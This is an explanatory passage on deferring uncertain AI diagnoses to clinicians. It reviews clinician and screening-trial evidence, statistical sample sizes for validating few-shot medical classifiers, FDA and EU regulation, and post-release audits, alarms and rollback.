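3. For these six cases, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw every prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each harmful one.

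Clinicians in the deferral group first had to answer a question to confirm that they understood the message. The correct answer was that the tool might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition, and that the clinician should make their own assessment.

The table shows the results for the 28 harmful predictions. A false negative is a condition that the clinician failed to treat or diagnose, and a false positive is one that the patient did not have.

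| | No AI | All predictions shown | Deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment, false negatives | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatment, false positives | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnosis, false negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnosis, false positives | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Wrong predictions clearly harmed the clinicians' decisions. Withholding them brought needless treatment back to its original level, but clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI, the rate a simulation would have used. Under the clinic's cost rule, missing 11 more of every hundred cases would add 1.1 to the expected loss for a deferred patient with a 10% chance of disease, which is more than half the cost of the review.

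The evidence for this increase is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The rise in untreated conditions was statistically significant, but Jabbour and colleagues had preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, and it recovered almost completely with deferral. The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not significant. Every clinician also did the no-AI cases first, so tiredness or haste in the later cases could explain part of the rise. A third group that did all nine cases without AI would have shown how much.

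The deferral mechanism was also much better than a real one. To separate clinicians' reaction to deferral from the quality of the deferral rule, Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to withhold every prediction they had marked as harmful and almost nothing else. About 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A rule based on uncertainty would let some confident errors through and withhold many more correct predictions. Losing those correct predictions would matter, because on the 107 predictions that were not withheld, which both groups saw, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in one group and 83% in the other. Across the withheld and shown sets, weighted by size, accuracy was roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with this near-perfect deferral.

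Finally, the doctors worked from written cases in an online survey that took about 20 minutes. With a patient in front of them, they may feel more pressure to be right, can order more tests, and may rely on the software more or less than they did in the survey.

### Why clinicians may have treated too little

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have read "the model defers to you" as a sign that the model had found nothing, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. Or the predictions that remained visible may have drawn their attention and caused availability bias. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily, and the clinician may settle on it as the only cause.

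The clinic's software only predicts whether a lesion is A or B, so when it defers a case, there is no other prediction to distract the doctor. If availability bias caused the undertreatment, the clinic's doctors may therefore be unaffected, but they could still undertreat patients if the cause was clinicians misreading the message.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest training clinicians to keep considering the conditions on which the model has deferred. Their data support this only slightly. Among the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, the false-negative rate for treatment was 37% with deferral and 35% without AI. Among the 181 who had not, it was 43% with deferral and 30% without AI. But this comparison was exploratory, and the survey was too small to test it. Those who had used the tools were also older, more often male, and more often physicians rather than nurse practitioners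 or physician assistants. Everyone in the deferral group had already had to choose the right definition in the knowledge check, so training would probably need practice cases with feedback.

### Deferral with a single question

An earlier experiment, reported in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), found that a deferral notice can improve decisions. The researchers asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. A model had deferred on all 80 photographs, and the researchers balanced the set so that the model was right on exactly half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both.

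Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with the deferral notice alone. The averages in the paper imply about 56% with the prediction alone and 59% with both. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice made people expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, but they did not measure how long people spent on each image.

Showing the model's prediction hurt accuracy because the same images tended to be difficult for both people and the model. On images that the model got right, participants were already right about 66% of the time, so the prediction could add little and raised their accuracy by 5.1 points. On images that the model got wrong, participants were close to guessing, and the wrong prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. People were also more likely to follow the model when they were unsure of their own answer. The same could happen with deferred medical cases,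 since images that are difficult for the model may also be difficult for doctors.

This experiment doesn't contradict the survey of clinicians. Its participants were not medical staff, they answered one question per image, and they already knew they were working with an AI model when they saw the images without a message. The main results also measure overall accuracy, which can rise even if people miss more animals. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the benefit of the notice will hold for other datasets or levels of expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the same test did better with the notice, but the effects of the messages differed somewhat from those in the main group.

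The experiment also shows that a reviewer's average accuracy can greatly overstate her accuracy on deferred cases. Individual volunteers had labelled the original collection with about 96% accuracy, while participants labelled only about 60% of the deferred images correctly. Most of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of the deferred images, although the two groups were different people. A clinic that uses a doctor's overall error rate in its cost rule could therefore overestimate her accuracy on the cases deferred to her.

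### Passing on the model's reasons

Some systems give the human guidance on the cases they defer. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built one that reads written reports of spinal scans to look for narrowing of the spaces around the nerves. A language model estimates the probability of narrowing and gives the best reason to think it is present and the best reason to think it is absent. If the system is uncertain, it passes the case and this guidance to a human.

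In a pilot study, 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them specialists in spinal disorders, judged the 30 most uncertain cases out of 540. Participants answered each case first and saw the guidance only if their answer differed from the model's. They could then change their answer or keep it. Every participant's accuracy improved with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. They also responded differently to the guidance depending on whether the model was right, so they weren't simply following it.

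The improvement may come from learning that the model disagrees rather than from the written reasons. In a yes-or-no task, the disagreement reveals the model's prediction, and the participant also gets a second look at the case. A comparison group that learned only of the disagreement would have isolated the effect of the reasons. The procedure also can't correct errors that the human and the model share. Suppose a doctor and a model each get 60% of deferred cases right and their errors are unrelated. Both are wrong on 16% of these cases, and she never sees guidance for them because the two agree, so even perfect use of the guidance would bring her to 84%. If they find the same cases difficult, the limit is lower.

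Participants in the pilot committed to an answer before they saw the model's opinion, which may explain why the opinion helped here but hurt with the wildlife images. To test this, researchers would need to show the same guidance to one group before they answer and to another group afterwards, preferably with clinicians as the participants.

### Breast screening trials

Prospective trials in breast screening have tested letting software decide which cases get less human attention. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, which is hard to sustain where radiologists are scarce. In the AI group of the Swedish MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*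 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,915 women, half of whom had standard double reading. The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, and the rate of false alarms was almost the same in both.

Because detection rates don't show how many cancers screening missed, researchers count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, just inside the trial's limit of a 20% increase. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without,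 and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

This is much stronger evidence than a survey or a simulation, because it comes from radiologists who knew the risk scores and were treating real patients. But every mammogram was still read by at least one radiologist. The software also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 to 10, so the trial can't separate the effect of the triage from the effect of the marks.

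A Spanish trial treated low-risk mammograms, those with AI scores from 1 to 7, as normal without any radiologist's review (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). These made up about 70% of examinations, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The trial applied both this strategy and standard double reading to the same 31,301 women. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that the AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, so it failed the trial's requirement that recalls not increase substantially. Some of the saved reading time would therefore go into follow-up examinations. The detection rates exclude any cancers that both strategies missed.

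In the retrospective analysis *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, leaving the mammograms with the five lowest scores unread would have removed 54% of examinations and 1.6% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. The unread group would also have included 24.3% of the interval cancers, so a low score can't rule out cancer. Radiologists had not caught these cancers at screening either, and some may not have been visible yet, so the analysis doesn't show that the software would have caused the misses.

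The trials support few-shot deferral only indirectly. They tested finished commercial or research products on a single, common screening task, whereas a few-shot learner produces a new classifier for each clinic. In MASAI, the software's makers had already calibrated the scores so that each covered about a tenth of examinations, and all the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines. The clinic, by contrast, has ten labelled images, perhaps 20 more for calibration, and a new scanner. The trials show that radiologists can work safely with a well-tested triage score, but they did not test whether a score based on ten images can be trusted as much.

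The software also sorted women by their risk of cancer rather than by its own uncertainty. When a disease is rare, nearly all predicted probabilities are below 50%, so the two rankings are almost the same. In a clinic where 40% of patients have condition B, the two rankings could be very different.

### More deferrals than the doctor can review

Suppose the clinic's software handles 200 images a day and defers 10% of them, so the doctor reviews 20. After a scanner change, the deferral rate rises to 35%, and she has 70 to review. At five minutes each, her daily reviews take almost six hours instead of 100 minutes.

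If the clinician has two hours a day, she can properly review 24 of the 70 deferred cases. If the other 46 wait, the backlog reaches 230 patients after five working days. If she tries to review all 70, she has 1.7 minutes per case. If the software diagnoses the 46 cases instead, it has to use images that its own rule marked as too uncertain, and with an error rate of 20% on these, it would make about nine wrong diagnoses a day.

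A limit on the deferral rate does not solve this problem. Bondi and colleagues chose the deferral thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on past data while keeping the deferral rate below a limit set by available human effort. Fixed thresholds keep the rate below that limit only while new images resemble the old ones. If the clinic instead defers a fixed number of cases each day, the workload stays constant, but after a scanner change the software decides more of the doubtful cases itself without anyone noticing. The clinic should therefore record how many cases cross the original threshold, even if it can't review them all.

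The clinic needs some spare review capacity even without a shift. With a 10% deferral rate, chance alone pushes the number of reviews above 24 on about one day in seven. A capacity of 28 would be enough on about 97% of days. No reasonable margin covers a rise to 70, so the clinic also needs a plan for that, such as taking the new scanner's images out of the automated process until new labels are available. Doctors would then have to take over those images, and a clinic that has cut staff because of the software may not have enough of them.

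Estimates of the time saved can also be too high when easy cases are assumed to take as long as deferred ones. Bondi and colleagues estimate that deferring 1% of 109,000 wildlife images a month would reduce human work from 302 hours to about 3. They calculate this at ten seconds per image, but also say that easy images take about one second. If only the deferred images took ten seconds, people could check the whole collection in about 33 hours. Deferral would then reduce the work by a factor of about 11 instead of 100.

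### What to tell the doctor

The notice should make clear that the software has not ruled anything out. Even clinicians who had just chosen the correct definition could misunderstand "The model defers to you." A more explicit notice would read "The software has not assessed this image. Condition B is still possible." Asking for an answer on each condition may not be enough to prevent misses, because the clinicians in the survey had to rate the likelihood of all three causes and still left more patients untreated.

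It is safer to hide the software's uncertain prediction until the doctor has recorded her own diagnosis. The wildlife experiment supports hiding it at first, and the spinal pilot suggests that showing it afterwards can help. In MASAI, radiologists similarly turned on the marks on the mammograms only after their first reading, although they could see the overall risk score from the start.

Telling the doctor why the model deferred could also help. If the image is ambiguous, she may need to order a biopsy, but if it comes from a scanner unfamiliar to the model, she may be able to diagnose it easily. Bondi and colleagues suggest that more detailed information about uncertainty might help, but they did not test this. A wrong reason could mislead her, and with ten labelled images a model can't reliably distinguish ambiguity from unfamiliarity.

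A single clinic would struggle to determine which wording works best. Detecting a rise in missed disease from 31% to 42% with 80% probability takes about 300 diseased patients for each of two messages. If the software defers 20 patients a day and two of them have condition B, the comparison would take 300 working days. Testing the messages on past cases with known diagnoses, spread over many clinicians, would be much faster. But it would share the survey's main weakness, which is that no patient's treatment depends on the answer.

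## Showing that the system is safe enough for clinical use

A few-shot learner may need only ten labels to learn a task, but showing that the result is safe takes far more. Suppose the clinic wants to be 95% confident that its software misses fewer than 1% of the diseased patients it decides on alone. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the software would get through $n$ such patients without a miss with probability $0.99^n$. The clinic needs this probability to be at most 5%:

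$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

The clinic therefore needs 299 diseased patients whom the software doesn't defer, and the software must miss none of them. To find that many, the clinic has to follow about $299/(\pi(1-d))$ patients, where $\pi$ is the prevalence and $d$ is the share of diseased patients deferred.

| Prevalence | Patients, no deferral | Patients, 60% of diseased deferred |
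|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9,967 | 24,917 |
| 10% | 2,990 | 7,475 |
| 40% | 748 | 1,869 |

Good deferral makes this test longer, because it leaves fewer diseased patients for the software to decide on. The clinic could instead limit automatic misses to 1% of all diseased patients, including those the software defers. At 3% prevalence, the test would then need about 10,000 patients, whatever the deferral rate. But if the software defers 60% of diseased patients, this limit allows it to miss 2.5% of the diseased patients it decides on.

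Good software can easily fail a test that allows no misses. Allowing one or two makes the test fairer but longer:

| Misses allowed | Diseased patients needed | Chance of passing, true miss rate 0.5% | Chance of passing, true miss rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The clinic has to choose the row before the test starts. Research papers rarely test on this many cases. Tang and Chen tested their medical model on 126 to 200 cases for each kind of task, and state that their results are not evidence of clinical readiness. Even a test with no misses in 200 diseased patients would show only that the miss rate is below 1.5%.

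A similar-sounding claim, that fewer than 1% of the patients the software clears have the disease, is much easier to prove. The clinic needs only 299 cleared patients, none of them ill. But the software could meet this limit and still miss 30% of the ill patients. At 3% prevalence, 30 of 1,000 patients are ill. If the software cleared nine of them and all 970 healthy patients, only 9 of the 979 cleared patients, or 0.9%, would be ill.

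Using stored images from patients known to have the disease would also shorten the test, because the clinic would not have to wait for 299 cases to arrive. The test would be valid only if the stored cases were as hard to recognise as future ones, and an archive may contain mostly advanced disease. A new scanner would also have no archive to draw on.

### Validating the procedure instead of each model

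Testing on the 299 patients validates only one fitted classifier. If the clinic adds labels or replaces its scanner, it gets a different classifier and has to start the test again. The developer could instead validate the adaptation procedure by applying it to many held-out tasks and checking whether each resulting classifier is safe. The procedure consists of the pretrained model, the way staff choose the support set, the fitting method and the deferral rule, all of which must stay fixed.

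If 59 randomly chosen tasks all pass, the developer can be 95% confident that the procedure works on at least 95% of tasks. With 299 diseased patients per task, this takes 17,641 in total, but the developer collects them only once and later clinics can rely on the result.

A smaller version of the test uses one randomly chosen diseased patient from each of 299 tasks. If the procedure misses none of them, its average miss rate over tasks is probably below 1%. But the average would also be 1% if the procedure missed 20% of diseased patients on one task in twenty and none on the others.

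A small local test could catch a failure that large. Suppose earlier tests suggest that the miss rate is 0.5% on 95% of tasks and 20% on the rest. A new clinic's task then has a 5% chance of being one of the bad ones. If the software correctly identifies 20 diseased patients in a row there, Bayes' rule lowers that chance to 0.07%. If the bad tasks had a miss rate of only 3%, the same 20 patients would lower the chance from 5% to just 3.1%. A procedure's strong record therefore greatly reduces the number of local cases needed to rule out a gross failure, but helps little with a moderate one.

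All this assumes that the new clinic's task comes from the same population as the developer's tasks. Fifty-nine pairs of skin conditions photographed with one hospital's camera are weak evidence about a new scanner, however many images each pair has. The clinic must also choose its support set as the developer did, so it can't use textbook examples if the developer used random patients with biopsies.

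### Pooling sites

Ten clinics could pool 30 diseased patients each to reach 300. If all ten use the same fitted classifier, and it is equally accurate everywhere, this is as good as 300 patients from one clinic. But suppose the classifier misses 5% of diseased patients at one clinic and none at the other nine. It then has a 21% chance of getting through all 300 without a miss. The pooled claim that it misses fewer than 1% of diseased patients would be true, since the average miss rate is 0.5%, but the miss rate at that one clinic would be five times the claimed limit. With no misses among its own 30 patients, each clinic can claim only that its miss rate is below 9.5%.

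Pooling patients across clinics gives even weaker evidence when each clinic fits its own classifier. Results from the 300 patients then measure the fitting procedure's average performance across ten sites, which is a small sample.

### Running silently beside clinicians

In a silent trial, the software records a diagnosis or a deferral for every patient, but the clinicians don't see its output and care continues as before. The clinic gets results on its own patients, at the real disease prevalence, without exposing anyone to the software's mistakes. A 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists this "shadow deployment" as a possible kind of evidence, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

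Running the system silently makes the test safer but doesn't shorten it. A clinic that sees 20 patients a day, with 10% prevalence and 60% of diseased patients deferred, would need about 374 working days to complete the test, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

The trial also needs a reliable diagnosis for each patient, including those whom both the doctor and the software consider healthy. Otherwise, if doctors miss 10% of cases and the software misses the same ones, the trial records agreement instead of errors. Follow-up can later reveal some of the missed cases, such as interval cancers in breast screening. Because clinicians never receive a deferral in a silent trial, it can't show whether a deferral notice would change their decisions, as one did in the survey of hospital clinicians.

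### Withdrawing review by stages

The clinic can begin with a doctor reviewing every patient, then let her skip a growing random share of those the software decides on. Suppose it wants unreviewed misses to stay below 1% of the diseased patients in this group. After $n$ diseased patients without a miss, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, and she can skip a share that keeps the product below 1%:

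| Diseased patients checked, no misses | Upper limit on miss rate | Share she can skip |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 20% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 299 | 1.0% | All, apart from audits |

Staged release takes more diseased patients than full review to reach the last row, about 470 compared with 299, because the doctor checks fewer patients at each stage. In exchange, the clinic saves some of her time early and limits harm while the software is still unproven.

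A miss has to count against the software, because a clinic that restarts the count after every miss will eventually pass by luck. After one miss, the clinic needs 473 diseased patients in total for the last row.

In few-shot learning, every review produces a label that could improve the classifier, but refitting the classifier means that the earlier checks tested a different model. The clinic could save its new labels for occasional updates and test each update as a new version. If the developer has also validated the procedure for larger support sets, the clinic has some evidence about the new version before testing it.

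### What US law and guidance require

Manufacturers must generally make a new submission to FDA before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, creating an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan FDA has already authorised. According to Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of an FDA document, the law also lets FDA demand performance requirements for these changes and notification if the device doesn't work as intended.

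FDA guidance gives more detail but is not binding. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a text from December 2024. In the earlier text, FDA recommends that a plan describe each change, the tests it must pass and its risks. The manufacturer should set acceptance criteria in advance and drop any change that fails them. A plan may include changes that differ between clinical sites if it explains which local conditions justify them. FDA will also consider updates that software makes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit the range of these updates. Test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data. FDA asks manufacturers how they will determine the sample size, but doesn't prescribe one.

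Its hypothetical examples show where FDA draws the line:

| Device | Change its plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specification | A heat-sensing camera |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for one group of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
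| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | More types of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung |

The collapsed-lung function needs a new submission even though it uses the same images and is just as accurate as the original function.

None of these devices is a few-shot learner, so applying the guidance to few-shot learning requires interpretation. If FDA has authorised software to tell condition A from condition B, adapting it to a new scanner with ten images resembles the smartphone example, and a plan could probably cover the change. Using ten images to adapt it to two other conditions resembles the collapsed-lung example because it gives the software a new use. One plan therefore probably can't cover a product meant to learn any pair of skin conditions.

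A new support set can alter the diagnosis of every later patient, just as retraining can, so it is safer to treat it as a modification. A manufacturer might argue that it is only an input, especially if the model takes its examples in a prompt and its parameters never change. If it is treated as a modification, the plan would need a fixed adaptation procedure and a local acceptance test. Validation over many tasks could supply much of the evidence before sale, but under the guidance the manufacturer should also compare each modified version with the original and with the previous one. The guidance doesn't specify whether 20 local cases would be enough.

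The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers the whole life of a device, but it is a draft marked "Not for implementation". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

The approach described in the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI (FDA, 2026) comes closer to validating a procedure. It is a "competency assessment" modelled on how physicians train and qualify, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical conditions. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That would suit staged release, but the discussion paper is not guidance and sets no policy.

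### What EU law requires

In the EU, diagnostic software falls under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Most of it needs a certificate from an independent assessor, called a notified body, and the manufacturer must keep collecting evidence on safety and performance after sale. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices.

Those extra duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national oversight. Cooley reports that the deadline for AI that serves as a safety component in medical devices and other regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A clinic's supplier must already comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which the new regulation did not postpone. Once both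 laws apply, the European Commission may limit AI Act requirements where product law gives equivalent protection.

Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn after sale, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. This exemption resembles the American change control plan.

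The article doesn't mention support sets. A provider can describe its adaptation procedure in advance, but it can't know which classifier the procedure will produce from a clinic's ten images. The provider could more easily claim the exception if its documents also named the two conditions, the permitted scanners and the minimum performance. Device makers find the rule unclear. DLA Piper reports that their trade association, MedTech Europe, complained in November 2025 about the definition of "substantial modification".

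### Why deferred cases can't reveal confident errors

After release, most of the clinic's confirmed diagnoses will come from patients the software deferred to a doctor. The clinic can't use these labels to measure how often the software is confidently wrong. In the earlier example, the support set had no images of the red form of condition B. If the software gives every red lesion a 1% chance of B, it will clear them all without a doctor seeing them.

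Suppose the software defers 100 of 1,000 patients and clears or treats the other 900. It may have missed two cases of red B among the 900, or it may have missed 40. The deferred patients and their diagnoses are the same either way, so analysing their records can't show which happened. Adding their labels to the support set won't help either, because it adds no examples of red lesions. Some missed patients will return with worse symptoms, but that evidence comes late, and others may go to a different hospital.

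### Audits, alarms and rollback

The clinic can find these errors by auditing a random sample of the patients the software did not defer. A doctor diagnoses each patient without knowing the software's answer and orders a biopsy if the image is unclear. With a 5% audit, she checks 45 of the 900 patients, and each missed case she finds represents about 20 in the whole group. If there are 40 missed cases, she will find two on average, but she has a 12% chance of finding none.

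One missed case is not enough reason to stop the software. Suppose 0.5% of cleared patients normally have B, and the clinic audits 200 of them at a time. If the clinic raises an alarm at four or more missed cases, about 2% of audits will give a false alarm. If the share with B rises to 3%, an audit has an 85% chance of detecting the rise. At five minutes per patient, each audit takes nearly 17 hours of a doctor's time, not counting any biopsies.

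An alarm on the deferral rate is faster and needs no labels. For the clinic that normally defers 20 of its 200 daily images, an alarm at 33 or more would detect a jump to 70 on the first day. A rise from 20 to 24 a day would rarely trigger it, but over 20 days it would produce about 480 deferrals instead of 400, a difference of more than four standard deviations.

The clinic also needs an alarm for too few deferrals, because unfamiliar images can lower the deferral rate, as they did with CLIP in Akhtar and Tanveer's tests. This alarm can't replace audits, because the deferral rate may not change when the software confidently clears red lesions.

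When an alarm goes off, the clinic should first return the affected patients to full review by a doctor. The repair then depends on the cause. If the disease has become more common but looks the same, correcting the probabilities for the new prevalence may be enough. If the scanner has changed, the clinic probably needs a new support set. The data for recalibration should include labels from the random audits, weighted to account for each patient's chance of selection, because a correction fitted only to deferred cases would be tuned to difficult patients.

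Each repair creates a new version that needs its own test. The clinic can run the new version on the same patients as the old one, without showing clinicians its output, and examine the cases where the two disagree. It should also run the new version on stored images of earlier patients, because if the new version recognises red B, some people whom the old one cleared may need to come back. In its guidance on change control plans, FDA asks manufacturers whether they will rerun earlier patients' data in this way, and whether they have criteria for returning a device to a previous version.

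For such a rollback, the clinic has to keep the support set, parameters, temperature and deferral thresholds of every version. Rollback works if the update caused the problem. If a new scanner caused it, the previous version may be even less suitable, because its support set came from the old scanner. Doctors then have to review every patient until a new version has passed its test.
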